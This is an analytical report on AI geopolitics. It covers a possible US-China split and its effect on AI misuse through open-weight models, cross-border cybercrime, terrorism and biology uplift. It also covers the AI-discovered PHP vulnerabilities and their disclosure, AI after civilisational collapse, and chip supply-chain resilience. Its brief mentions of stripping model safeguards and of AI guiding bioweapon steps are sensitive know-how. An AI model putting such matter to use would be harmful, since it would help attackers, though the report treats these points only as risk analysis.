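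Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quoted Xi's call to keep AI under human control but did not mention a military agreement. Neither account described a way to check that armies were keeping such a promise. Checking would be very hard, because a human who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is technically involved.

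The two leaders still disagree about AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip restrictions that week. Bessent told CNBC that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep its technological lead, but he also said the United States wanted to reduce its risks from China without cutting economic ties.

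*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of informal meetings at universities and think tanks where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers they share. These meetings could continue if official talks broke down, provided both governments still let the experts travel.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the US and Chinese governments should get used to talking before an emergency. A war would probably destroy that habit just as both sides began to rely more on military AI. The next test is likely to come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

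## Would a split make misuse easier or harder?

A split would probably make misuse easier. It might keep new models from criminals and terrorists for a few more months, but it would also make it harder for police to catch people who misused AI and for engineers to warn one another about the weaknesses AI discovers. The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

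### Who could get capable models?

Each bloc would have good reason to guard its best model, which could help its army, spies and companies, and would help its rival's just as much if stolen. Governments would probably let only trusted customers use the model, and only through the developer's servers. This would also limit misuse, because the developer could watch for suspicious requests, block users and repair faulty safeguards.

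The same governments might still want developers to give away slightly weaker models. Once a rival has something just as good, keeping a model secret gains little, while giving it away can win allies. A country whose ministries and companies build their software around a Chinese model is more likely to buy other Chinese technology. The White House made a similar case for American models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said open models have "geostrategic value". Publishing weights suits China especially well because customers can then run the models on their own chips, and China has too few chips to serve many foreign customers from its own data centres.

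A government that releases an open-weight model to win over its allies also gives it to everyone else. A downloaded model works without any connection to its developer, so a government can ban new downloads but can't recall existing copies. Users can also strip out the safeguards with a little extra training. Chip controls don't help much, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A criminal gang could run a large model on one or two servers, which it could rent, or buy from smugglers.

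How long a dangerous ability stays restricted therefore depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, as Britain's AI Security Institute found, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between August and November. The wait is probably longer for models that can carry out the most difficult attacks.

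A split could widen or narrow this gap. Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models, so if they fell three months further behind, defenders would have about three more months to prepare. But if the blocs competed for allies by releasing newer models, defenders could lose that time.

### Who would catch the people misusing them?

To catch a hacker abroad, investigators usually need another government to preserve computer records, identify suspects and arrest them. Even unfriendly governments sometimes help. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from companies around the world. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and this cooperation collapsed. That August, China suspended its work with the United States on drug trafficking, cross-border crime and legal assistance after Nancy Pelosi, then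 speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

In a lasting split, such breaks could become permanent. A gang could work safely from one bloc as long as it attacked only the other, and its hosts might find it useful.

Cooperation within each bloc might improve. In October 2026 the main American and British cybercrime and cybersecurity agencies (the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK) joined agencies from five other countries to publish *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*. They warned that hackers were stealing data worldwide with the help of a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. Seven countries can gather more evidence than one, but none of them can arrest anyone in China. The newest of the eight software flaws they listed dates from 2023, so these hackers can do a lot of damage without AI finding new flaws for them.

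### Would smaller wars lead to worse terrorism?

Rival blocs that avoid fighting each other may still arm opposite sides in other countries' wars, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Kempkey and colleagues asked whether such wars would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism, which they calculate as

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}.$$

They judged how likely each factor was to rise as AI advances, for three kinds of help that terrorists might get:

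| Source of help | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help in working with other groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

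On the British intelligence scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "realistic possibility" means 40–50%. An increase that is "highly likely" could still be small. But the three factors multiply, so if each rose by 20%, the expected harm would rise by 73%.

People in war zones learn skills that are hard to get from a manual or a chatbot, such as how to use a weapon when the enemy is trying to stop it. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion later to learn more about drones, so that training can't explain the rise. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that what has spread so far is human skill, not AI.

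AI could make it easier to plan an attack alone. It can answer questions and adapt its advice as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is a police informant. Several people used AI to plan attacks in 2025, although there is little evidence that it made the attacks worse. AI might also help governments organise armed groups abroad. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied militias, and AI might make such work faster, but nobody has yet seen this happen.

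Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm. But they rate only one of the nine possible increases as likely in the near term, a higher success rate from skills learned in war zones. Many armed groups also avoid mass killing because they depend on local people for recruits and money. A split that caused no new wars would add much less danger, since about 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries already in conflict.

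### How much does AI help a beginner?

AI models outperform experts on many written tests of biology, but these tests don't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the ordinary internet.

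The AI made no significant difference. Four people with AI finished the core set of tasks (about 5%), compared with five without it (about 7%). With so few finishers, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Across all the tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

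The trial is good evidence that AI hadn't made laboratory work easy for beginners by mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since. If the length of software tasks they can complete kept doubling every seven months, today's models can handle tasks about five times as long as the trial's models could. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, AI has also overtaken human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. Neither result measures how much better AI has become at teaching hands-on work. But in a December 2025 study cited by Kempkey and colleagues, the research organisation RAND found that models could guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons.

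An attacker would still need money, materials and a way to avoid detection, so a large biological attack by an untrained person still looks unlikely. But the 2025 trial can't rule out that current models have made such an attack much easier.

The evidence is stronger for hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself. In 2026, researchers using AI found ways to break into servers through PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The researchers were experts, though, so this doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same tools.

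### How engineers repaired PHP

A PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it then, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Calif was checking PHP as part of an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models the public can't use (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026).

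The PHP Foundation kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while its developers wrote a fix. It also gave the fix early to companies that distribute PHP, so that their customers could install it as soon as it became public.

The secrecy broke down two days before the planned release, when news of the flaws leaked and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, one of the distributors, released the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it while most users were still waiting for it, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up.

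The PHP Foundation released the fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By the next day attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October, and that another blamed Chinese hackers for breaking into servers linked to the US government. The Hacker News reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) that hackers who broke into a European government body appear to have used AI agents. Still, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security*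 that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking.

### Which steps would fail between hostile blocs?

A split would first make it harder to find software flaws. A bloc that guarded its best cybersecurity models would be unlikely to share them with engineers in the other bloc, even to check software that both used.

After a split, engineers would find it harder to trust companies in the other bloc with private reports of software flaws. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days. That year the government also punished Alibaba's cloud business for reporting a serious flaw in the widely used software Log4j to its American maintainers without promptly telling officials. Engineers in the other bloc might fear that anything they told a Chinese company would soon reach Chinese spies. Chinese engineers have reason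 to fear the same about American spies. America's National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could spy on people, until someone stole the tool it had used to exploit the flaw. In 2017 North Korean hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and Russia's interior ministry.

Early copies of a repair would be the hardest thing to share. Suppose companies need $d$ days to prepare and install a repair, and receive it $w$ days before the public does. If attackers need $a$ days after publication to work out an attack, the companies are exposed for about

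$$d - w - a$$

days. If $d$ is seven, $w$ is five and $a$ is two, they are just in time. Companies in a rival bloc that got no early copy would be exposed for five days, or nearly seven if attackers used AI to work out the attack within hours.

Both blocs could still get the final repair, because anyone can download PHP. But many people never install repairs, and the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get this one. The first repair was also incomplete. PHP's developers had to correct it in November, when they also fixed six other critical flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

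### Warning allies about weak encryption

Governments handled a more sensitive discovery differently. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. It had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC wouldn't say which kinds of encryption were weak, but said there was no immediate threat and it didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

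The United States would be very unlikely to give China the same briefing, since it could use the weaknesses to read Chinese messages. But secrecy might not protect American messages for long. AI companies discovered the weaknesses, and Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so a Chinese developer might find them too.

However, much of the practical advice was public. Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026) reported that the NSA and large technology companies urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption. Engineers had already developed encryption to withstand quantum computers, and it protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Companies in a rival bloc could therefore protect themselves without knowing exactly what the AI had found.

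A vague warning works only when a remedy already exists. PHP's developers had to know exactly what was wrong before they could fix it, and doctors would need an engineered virus's genetic sequence before they could design a vaccine. In January 2020 the American company Moderna finalized the design of its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Zhang Yongzhen, who led that work, had published the genome without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

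## Would AI be safer if civilization had to be rebuilt?

A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and stop chip production for decades. If the survivors rebuilt an industrial society, they would eventually decide again whether and how to build advanced AI. Their attempt might be safer than today's, but it would have to be clearly safer to make up for the chance that civilization never recovers. Past catastrophes are only weak evidence that it would be.

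### What would survive?

Trained models would be among the easiest things to save, because people all over the world have copies of the leading open-weight models. The instructions for making new models would probably survive too. In 2020 GitHub stored a snapshot of its public software, including widely used AI tools, on film designed to last 1,000 years and put it in a disused Arctic coal mine. Ordinary disks fail much sooner, so survivors would have to keep copying the trained models to working disks.

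AI chips are poorly placed to survive a nuclear war. Most are in the United States, which would be a main target. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. Much of that will be in the Gulf, India, South Korea and Canada. The Southern Hemisphere would probably suffer least from a nuclear winter (years of cold that soot from burning cities could cause), but it will have few of the chips. It would have some electricity, since Brazil and New Zealand get more than half of theirs from dams, which need no imported fuel.

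Skilled engineers would be harder to replace than papers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design depends on skills that nobody can fully write down. If the designers trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb. The Independent explained that even an experienced scientist may need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to learn such skills.

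The same is probably true of chipmaking, which needs thousands of engineers who learned on the job. AI software depends less on unwritten skill, because a good programmer can build a small transformer from published descriptions. After a few decades, survivors might therefore know how to train AI but not how to make chips for it.

### How long would the chips last?

Bianca Schroeder, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Popular Science that most computer components she studies show signs of ageing, but that people rarely run computers long enough to find out when they fail.

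One of the best records of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs and finds that about 22% failed at least once, mostly through memory errors. Cooling made a big difference. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that over 95% of the GPUs at the bottom of each cabinet, where the cold air came in, survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst.

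Today's AI chips run hotter. The failures in Meta's Llama 3 training run imply losses of about 8% a year, or 9% according to SpaceDaily. At 9%, with no new chips, half would fail in a little over seven years, and only 15% would still work after twenty. Survivors could slow the losses by storing some chips and taking parts from dead servers, but poor cooling and unsteady power could speed them up.

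Large training runs would become difficult first. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), based on two and a half years of errors in one American system, projects that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to handle failures. A single server running a finished model could keep working much longer. The most advanced chips might also wear out soonest. TechSpot describes a thought experiment in which the programmer LaurieWired imagines a world that stops making chips. Older chips with thicker wires would outlast newer ones, because electric current slowly displaces the metal in a chip's wiring.

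Even so, AI development might continue after chip production stopped. Suppose 1% of the 57 million H100-equivalents expected to exist at the end of 2026 survived in places with electricity. If 9% of the remaining chips were lost each year, about 86,000 would be left after twenty years. In a year, they could in principle do about 50 times as many calculations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Survivors would have to collect the chips, connect them and find perhaps 100 megawatts of power, and they would need a strong reason to do so while food and medicine were still scarce.

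### Would civilization recover?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She thinks extinction is very unlikely even if 90% of people died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. In her view, it becomes more likely than not only when survivors number somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

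One reason is that leftover food and goods would give survivors between one and ten years to learn to feed themselves. Another is that they would live in scattered groups, so the failure of one would not doom the rest. If 800 groups of 10,000 people each had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be

$$0.99^{800} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}000}.$$

This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is too optimistic because a nuclear winter would hit many of them at once. With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the same assumptions give a 45% chance of extinction, though Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

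Regaining modern technology is a separate problem. In a draft she published later, Rodriguez considered a collapse that returned people to hunting and gathering. Leftover machines and books would help them. Her best guess was that they would regain today's technology in 100 to 3,700 years, or in up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She put the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

Those odds look too high, because they count only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. They also assume that people would industrialise again, but the industrial revolution has happened only once, whereas farming arose independently in several places. Rodriguez herself warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong, and said she had come to think permanent stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for a very long time. But if industry survived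 in even a few countries, recovery would be far easier than starting again from hunting and gathering.

### What values would a rebuilt society have?

*Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* argues that technology would probably recover from many kinds of collapse, but that morals and political institutions are far harder to predict. Nick Beckstead, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a catastrophe could stall or reverse moral and political progress. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill shares this worry, and expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded, and the world to be less democratic. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026), OscarD answers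 these arguments one by one and ends up unsure.

Beckstead and MacAskill fear that a catastrophe would weaken or destroy existing democracies. OscarD replies that a nuclear war would also devastate China and Russia, while the places likely to suffer least, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, but one published study also ranks Australia and New Zealand among the most resilient countries. The reply is fairly convincing about which governments would survive, but those countries have no leading-edge chip factories, so they might not be the ones to build advanced AI.

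MacAskill also thinks the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history. OscarD partly agrees, but expects memories of democracy to last for generations. OscarD argues that democratic institutions help economies grow, so the first society to industrialise again would probably be democratic. The link between democracy and growth is weaker than this argument suggests, since Britain industrialised when only a small minority of its people could vote, and the Soviet Union industrialised under a dictatorship.

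OscarD expects ruthless people to do well at first by looting, but thinks groups that cooperate would survive better over several years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a fairly humane culture might emerge again as civilization matured.

Catastrophes have sometimes made societies freer and sometimes led to persecution or dictatorship. The Black Death killed 30–60% of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. In Western Europe it helped end serfdom, because workers were scarce and could demand better terms. But in 1349 the people of Strasbourg burned hundreds of Jews to death after accusing them of causing the plague. Most of the new democracies in Europe after the First World War became dictatorships within twenty years. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies after the Second World War, but they had American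 money and years of occupation to help them. A nuclear war might leave no rich country able to provide such help.

These values would guide the second attempt to build AI. Beckstead thinks AI would be significantly more likely to end up with the wrong aims if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after catastrophes, added in a comment on OscarD's post that even temporarily worse values could become permanent if they shaped advanced AI before better values returned.

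They might not have long, because the builders would start with the first attempt's papers, code and models. Once the builders had enough chips, they could repeat in a few years what originally took decades.

### How much safer would the second attempt have to be?

Let $r_1$ be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if there is no collapse, and $r_2$ the chance that it does so after a collapse and recovery. Let $c$ be the chance that the collapse is permanent, because people die out, never regain advanced technology or fall under a dictatorship that never ends. The collapse lowers the total risk only if

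$$c + (1-c)\,r_2 < r_1, \quad \text{or} \quad r_2 < \frac{r_1 - c}{1-c}.$$

If AI risk is 20% now and a collapse has a 5% chance of being permanent, the second attempt must carry a risk below about 15.8%, about a fifth lower than the first, for the overall risk to fall. The table gives the break-even risk for other cases.

| AI risk now | 1% chance that collapse is permanent | 5% chance | 10% chance |
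|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | Can't be lower | Can't be lower |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | Can't be lower |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

All these numbers are illustrative. They also leave out the people the war would kill, so a world with safer AI could still be far worse.

For someone who thinks AI risk is 50% today, a second attempt would only have to be slightly safer to break even, but at 5%, possibly no second attempt could be safe enough. A rebuilt world could also have another nuclear war before it developed advanced AI. If each of two collapses had a 5% chance of being permanent, the break-even risk would fall from 15.8% to 11.4%.

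Beckstead doubts that the second attempt would be safer. He argues that people can't prepare well for AI decades before it arrives, whereas the quality of the scientists and institutions in charge will matter whenever it comes. A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, objected that extra time could improve the scientists and institutions too. Mindermann's case is somewhat stronger now than in 2015, because survivors would have capable models to study. But as with a shorter delay, the time would help only if people had the chips and the freedom to do the research.

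### Does disaster teach caution?

Survivors of a nuclear war might be more careful with dangerous technology, but Beckstead objects that people learn narrow lessons from disasters. The 1918 flu killed 50–100 million people. Experts still cite it when they call for better pandemic defences, but it did much less to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. It also did not stop research on the virus. In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the virus in a laboratory to learn why it had been so deadly.

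Governments have also been more careful about using terrible weapons than about building them. After gas attacks in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production. Armies in Europe largely avoided gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but by then German chemists had invented nerve agents, which were far deadlier. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet a plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. This caution would help less with AI, because developers could lose control of a system before anyone decided to use it.

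People can fear an enemy more than they fear a technology. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, then built nuclear weapons and a huge secret biological weapons programme. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, renounced nuclear weapons, but it had American protection. Survivors who still had enemies and no protector would probably want AI more.

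Some societies have rejected a technology after an accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. But caution can fade when people need what the technology provides. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and has since restarted more than a dozen.

How survivors felt about AI would therefore depend partly on what they blamed for the war. In OscarD's scenario, a country losing the race to superintelligence panics and attacks. Survivors of that war might reject AI as Italians rejected nuclear power. If the war began over Taiwan or through a false alarm, survivors would be more likely to blame the enemy, and might welcome AI in hospitals that had lost their doctors. OscarD and MacAskill expect any increase in caution to be small, and OscarD adds that countries might become more suspicious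 of one another instead.

None of these modern disasters killed more than about 5% of the world's people, so they are a weak guide to a war that killed half. If rebuilding took thirty years, many of the people in charge would remember the war, whereas after 200 years they would know it only from books. Leaders who remembered the war would probably be more cautious, but they would have less extra time to learn how to make AI safe.

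## What does resilience mean for an AI supply chain, and does it make AI safer?

A resilient AI supply chain would keep chips, power and skilled people available during a war or split, or restore them quickly. That would protect the industry's output and the services that run on AI. It could also make AI more dangerous, because if an enemy can't cut the supply chain, a government may not be able to either, even to stop a reckless project.

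### Measuring resilience

In 2022 the US president's economic advisers described resilience as the ability of supply chains to recover quickly from unexpected events. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) defines it as the ability to supply goods at a fairly steady cost in many circumstances, and adds that it is worth having only at a reasonable price. A company can withstand a shock by using its stocks, recover by repairing the damage, or adapt by changing its suppliers or designs. Taiwan's chipmakers got through the 2026 helium shortage largely by adapting. They switched to American helium while Qatar's plants were still years from full repair.

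Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, measure a company's exposure with two numbers. A supplier's time to recover, $R$, is how long it takes to return to full output after a disruption. The time to survive, $S$, is how long the rest of the supply chain can keep going without any loss once that supplier stops. The losses therefore last for

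$$\max(0,\; R - S).$$

If AI companies had six months of spare chips, and factories elsewhere took 20 months to replace TSMC's output, the companies would face a 14-month shortage. If replacement took five years, the shortage would last 54 months, and doubling the stock would only shorten it to 48.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested this approach at the carmaker Ford. Of the 4,534 sites they examined, 2,773 could have failed without reducing Ford's sales, but a failure at any of 408 others would have done very serious damage. Some of the worst risks came from parts on which Ford spent relatively little. AI companies could easily overlook the same kind of risk in the cheap components of their servers.

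The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disruption is, so it's useful for wars that nobody can forecast well. In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used it to predict that covid would force thousands of American and European factories to slow down or close by mid-March. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) notes that news reports soon confirmed the prediction. But the results depend on accurate recovery times, which suppliers tend to underestimate. Companies also know little about their suppliers' suppliers.

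### Do companies invest enough in resilience?

A chipmaker that builds spare capacity pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a spare packaging plant costs $1 billion a year to keep ready. Each year there is a 5% chance of an outage in which the plant would earn its owner $10 billion and save its customers $40 billion. The expected total benefit is $2.5 billion a year, but the owner's share is only $500 million, so the owner won't build it.

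Bloomfield and Gordon call this the resilience externality. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, also conclude that suppliers tend to underinvest in resilience because the benefits often go to companies further down the supply chain. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2024), in *Optimal Resilience in Multitier Supply Chains*, point out that the problem can arise at every link, since one company's spending on resilience affects others throughout the network.

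Companies can also invest too much in resilience. If a cloud company hoards chips, much of what it earns in a shortage may be business taken from its rivals, which benefits the company but not society. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, show that this effect can be larger than the benefit to customers. In their model, companies can use a supplier at home, one abroad, or both. If customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, the government may do best to discourage backup suppliers. If customers' sensitivity stays constant and the government can't subsidise the final products, it should subsidise backup suppliers.

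Underinvestment seems more likely for AI chips. The model describes many companies selling competing products, while Bloomfield and Gordon expect underinvestment to be worst in bottleneck products with little competition. EUV machines, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory fit that description. But they acknowledge there is little direct evidence on whether companies invest too little.

These economic arguments mostly assume that people are better off with more of the product. If more AI chips also raise the risk of a catastrophe, the supply chain could be more resilient than is good for society, even if companies invest less in resilience than their customers want.

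### What could make the supply chain more resilient?

The main options differ in how much they cost, how long they take and what they fail to protect:

| Measure | Cost | Time needed | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fabs outside Taiwan | High | Four years or more | Packaging, memory and server assembly |
| Stockpiles of chips | Very high | Months, if chips are available | Everything, once the stock runs out |
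| Second suppliers | High | One to three years | Shocks that hit both suppliers |
| Software that runs on several kinds of chip | Low | Months | The fabs that make those chips |
| Spare parts | Low | Months to two years | Factories that are badly damaged |
| Dispersed data centres with their own power | Moderate | One to several years | Fuel and new chips |
| Training engineers | Low | Several years | Machines and materials |

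**New fabs** cost much more to build in the United States than in Taiwan, but only slightly more to run. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says construction costs four to five times as much, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). Processing a wafer in Arizona costs less than 10% more, according to an estimate by the research firm TechInsights reported by TechPowerUp. The difference is small because equipment makes up over two thirds of the cost of a wafer, and its makers charge similar prices everywhere. TSMC expects its overseas fabs eventually to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points. At its latest quarterly revenue, that would be about $5.6–7.5 billion a year, or roughly 1% of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on data centres.

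**Stockpiles** would cost far more. If half of that data centre spending goes on chips, six months' supply would cost about $170 billion. If the chips lost 30% of their value each year as better ones appeared, holding them would cost about $50 billion a year. Idle chips would also be a hardware overhang, which a government could hand to a single project in an emergency. Storing old chips that would otherwise be scrapped would be cheaper than stockpiling new ones.

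Carmakers learned both the value and the limits of stockpiles in 2021, when a chip shortage cost them about $210 billion in revenue. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had asked suppliers to hold two to six months of chips, so it kept building cars in the spring of 2021 while competitors closed plants. But it cut its planned September output by 40% when covid outbreaks in South-East Asia interrupted its supply of parts.

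A second supplier helps most when it is in a different country from the first. Suppose that each year a supplier has a 5% chance of failing on its own, and each country has a 5% chance of a disruption that stops every supplier there. A company with one supplier then has a 9.8% chance of losing its supply. Adding a second supplier in the same country lowers this to 5.2%, while adding one in another country lowers it to about 1%. Besides TSMC, AMD's newest AI system relies on two packaging companies, ASE and Siliconware, but both are Taiwanese.

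Intel is becoming a more realistic alternative for making processors. TrendForce relays a report that up to 85% of the chips from Intel's newest process now work, compared with 65% before. But a backup supplier may not have enough capacity if many companies need it at once.

**Portable software** makes a developer less dependent on one chip designer. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC makes the processors for all three, so portability would do little to replace production lost in a Taiwan war. It would still let developers use whichever chips they could find.

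**Spare parts** matter for data centres as well as fabs. By 2024 customers were waiting up to two years for new electrical transformers, and prices had risen as much as four- to ninefold in three years, according to Bloomfield and Gordon. Even at those prices, a spare transformer costs little compared with leaving a building full of AI chips idle.

**Dispersed data centres** would limit the damage from any one attack, but they cost more to build and connect than a few large sites. Gas turbines at each data centre would keep it running during a grid failure, but only while it could get gas.

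**Training engineers** is cheap compared with building fabs. Labour accounts for less than 2% of the cost of a wafer, so even doubling wages would barely change the price. Experienced workers are harder to get. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab by about a year, partly because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

### What are governments doing?

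The largest American programme combines public money with pressure on foreign companies to build in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing. Donald Trump's administration has also bought shares in Intel and in the rare earth miner MP Materials. A trade deal with Taiwan in January 2026 included promises of $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to America.

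By July, TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, enough for 12 fabs and packaging plants. On 4 December its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that formal company and government statements still gave the total as $265 billion that day.

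Chip factories are opening more slowly than companies announce them. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into its third in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It aims to offer advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). If the annual risk of an invasion of Taiwan is 11%, as Manifold forecasts implied, the chance of one by the end of 2028 is about 21%. Amkor's nearby packaging plant could open earlier in 2028 and reduce the exposure to an invasion.

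Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in January 2029, which looks unrealistic for the most advanced chips. Even after TSMC completes all the projects it had announced by July, Arizona will have only about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and finer processes. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference before competition with China reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of workers and water.

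The United States is also trying to coordinate its allies through the Pax Silica Declaration, launched in December 2025 to make the technology supply chain less dependent on single points of failure. GovCIO Media & Research's *Geopolitical Tensions Highlight Need for Resilient AI Supply Chains* lists ten signatories, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, calling "complete technological self-containment" unrealistic for any country. Two other signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, came under Iranian attack within months, so spreading a supply chain among friendly countries can add some risks while reducing others.

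Allied countries have their own programmes. Japan is subsidising Rapidus, a new company that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. South Korea gives its chipmakers large tax breaks, mostly for building at home, although SK Hynix also plans a memory packaging plant in Indiana. The European Union's Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but in April 2025 the EU's auditors judged this very unlikely. TSMC's joint factory in Dresden will make older kinds of chip, which would help carmakers far more than AI developers.

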